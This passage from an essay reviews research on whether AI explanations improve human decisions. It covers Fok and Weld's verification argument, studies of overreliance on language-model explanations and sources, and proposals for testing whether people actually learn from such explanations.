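Fok and Weld generalize from the mazes, arguing that an explanation helps a person and a machine do better together only to the extent that the person can use it to verify the answer. They collected 29 tasks from earlier studies. In five, people could use the explanation to check the answer, and in all five the person and machine together did better than either alone. In 21 others they did not. In the remaining three, the pair also did better than either alone, but people may have done just as well with only the machine's answer and its confidence.

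Even a bad adviser is useful if people can check its answers. Suppose an AI is right only 10% of the time, but anyone can see immediately when it is right. A person who is right 80% of the time alone can accept the AI's correct answers and do the rest herself, so together they will be right 82% of the time (10% plus 80% of the other 90%). If she couldn't tell the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones, she would do better to ignore it.

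The score of five out of five is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking when they already knew the experiments' results. They also count a trivia experiment by Shi Feng and Jordan Boyd-Graber as a success, but Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, had earlier listed what appears to be the same experiment among those where the AI would have done better alone. The maze experiment is stronger evidence, because the researchers assigned people to the drawn or the written route in advance, and both routes contained the same information.

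Whether a person can check an answer also depends on what she knows, as it did with the chemistry of tetracycline. Fok and Weld accept this and connect it with research on human groups, which tend to adopt a right answer if members who couldn't find it can still recognize it. The groups that solved the puzzle about Linda and Patrick are an example.

The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment had no equivalent of the wall in the maze. An image can show that a program relied on part of an X-ray, but a doctor who agrees that the area looks suspicious still doesn't know whether the patient has pneumonia. Sarah Jabbour told Michigan Medicine that researchers need to develop better tools for explaining a model's decisions to clinicians. But if Fok and Weld are right, better pictures of what influenced the program will do little to help a doctor diagnose a particular patient, though they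 might reveal a flaw serious enough to make the doctor stop trusting the program, such as reliance on something outside the lungs.

Even then, a program can give the right answer for a bad reason, so a doctor who rejects the diagnosis on seeing the picture may be rejecting a correct one. If she only sets it aside, she has to start again from the X-ray and has saved no time.

Fok and Weld think that, for a single decision, it matters less whether an explanation accurately describes how the machine reached its answer. The surgeon's checkable argument suggested the same. A route through a maze is equally easy to check whether the AI found it by searching or by a lucky guess.

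### Language models that explain without being asked

Most of the systems in these experiments were older than ChatGPT or worked quite differently from it. They gave an answer, and researchers added highlighted words or a picture to explain it. A language model usually supports its answer with several sentences, whether or not the user wanted to know why.

Early experiments suggested that people find explanations and supporting passages too convincing. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked factual claims with the help of a model's explanations, passages from a search, or both. Their confidence averaged above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when their verdicts were wrong. The study had only 16 people in each condition.

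Steyvers and colleagues, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were, sensibly, less confident in an answer if the model wrote "I am not sure" than if it wrote "I am somewhat sure". But they were also more confident when the explanation was longer, even though the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The models in the experiment, such as GPT-3.5, are long out of date, but the finding is about how people respond to explanations.

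In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. Participants took contradictions as a sign that an answer was unreliable, and looked for sources to check it. One participant reported being able to rely on ChatGPT more when it gave more explanation.

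The researchers then gave 308 people difficult factual questions, with answers from a made-up model called Theta. Each person saw right and wrong answers, with and without an explanation, and with and without links to sources. The explanations gave details that supported the answer, so they were mainly reasons to believe it. For the Olympics question, the details might be the years each city held the Games.

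People relied more on answers that came with explanations, whether the answers were right or wrong. Links to sources worked better, because people who saw them relied less on wrong answers and more on right ones, though the gain for right answers was smaller than with explanations. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so, and this result may depend on those three.

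The result for sources seems to support Fok and Weld, because a link gives people something to check, but only if they open it. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier experiment on search with a language model in which participants rarely opened the links, and hardly anyone clicks through from Google's AI summaries. If a link reduces overreliance only when somebody follows it, links may help much less in ordinary use than in an experiment where people are trying to get the right answer.

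Kim and colleagues also found that people who saw an explanation or sources were less likely to say they would ask a follow-up question. That is fine if the answer was right and they had understood it, but explanations of wrong answers raised reliance too, so at least some people had stopped asking when they still needed to. C. Thi Nguyen had predicted something like this, arguing that a feeling of clarity leads people to stop inquiring too early.

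How much this matters depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose explanations make people accept ten more of every hundred right answers and ten more of every hundred wrong ones. Suppose also that people who reject a right answer get the question wrong, and people who reject a wrong answer get it right. If the model is right half the time, the gains and losses cancel out. If it is right 95% of the time, people gain 9.5 right answers per hundred questions and lose 0.5. So as models improve, explanations that simply make people agree may become helpful on average. But the remaining mistakes will be harder to catch, because their explanations will be just as well written.

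People can become overconfident after seeing a model's answer, even without an explanation. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,364 participants, some of whom saw a model's answer and how confident the model was. Their accuracy rose from 62.4% to 69.9%, but their average confidence rose from 68.5% to 84.5%, so the gap between the two grew from about six points to nearly 15. An experimenter who finds that people are overconfident after reading an explanation therefore needs a comparison group that saw only the answer, because the answer itself may cause much of the overconfidence.

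In 2026, Lack and colleagues argued that seeing a model's chain of thought makes it natural for users to treat the model as something that can take over their reasoning, because text like "I initially assumed X, but on reflection" resembles a person thinking. They don't claim that this is enough to make people defer. People also have to believe that the model is better than they are at the task. For example, few people would ask a random stranger to calculate the dose of a drug, even though they know that strangers can think.

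This claim rests on argument rather than experiment, but it could be tested. Experimenters could give everyone the same answers, with either a visible chain of thought or an ordinary explanation of the same length. They could tell half of each group that the model had done better than experts on such questions, and tell the other half that it had done worse. If Lack and colleagues are right, the chain of thought should increase deference mainly among people who think the model is better than they are. If it increases deference equally in both halves, people are responding only to the appearance of reasoning, much as people at the photocopier seemed to respond to a "because" that gave no real reason.

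Lack and colleagues cite research suggesting that people may trust an AI more as soon as it offers something that looks like an explanation, even if the content is random and unrelated to the answer.

### Whether people understood more

Nearly all of these experiments measure whether people gave the right answer, how confident they were or how much they liked the explanation. Fok and Weld explicitly set aside what people understand, because their subject is the quality of decisions. That is reasonable for someone designing a tool to advise doctors, but it means the results can't show whether explanations fail to give people the understanding that many of them want.

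People can check an answer without understanding much of it. Someone who follows a highlighted line to the exit of a maze knows that the exit is right, but has probably learned nothing about solving mazes. Similarly, after programs checked the Riemann proof, mathematicians were certain of the theorem but couldn't explain it. An explanation can also teach something without improving a decision. The patient who already avoids milk will make the same choice after he hears about calcium, so an experimenter who measured only that choice would conclude that the explanation had no effect.

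The review of medical imaging describes one exception, a study that randomly assigned 118 people to one of three kinds of explanation and measured their understanding, trust and satisfaction. Counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change for the program to give a different answer, did best on all three measures. This fits Stephen Grimm's view that a person who understands something can say what would have happened if things had been different. But the participants weren't experts, and all three kinds of explanation, like the surgeon's "what if" queries, describe the program rather than the disease.

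Fok and Weld mention that explanations might teach people about the task itself. If a machine is much better than people at a task, and its explanations show which patterns it uses, people might be able to use those patterns later without it. Trouche, Sander and Mercier tested for this sort of learning by giving people new puzzles to solve alone after a group discussion.

The same test would be easy to add to experiments on machine advice. Jabbour and colleagues started each clinician with two patients and no AI. They could have ended with two more patients without AI, and compared the clinicians who had seen explanations with those who had seen only predictions. If the explanations had taught anything about diagnosis, the clinicians who saw them should do better on the last two patients, even if both groups had been equally accurate with the program's advice. Adding a patient whose illness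 had an unfamiliar cause would show whether clinicians could apply what they had learned to a new case, as the man taking tetracycline must when he picks up an antacid.
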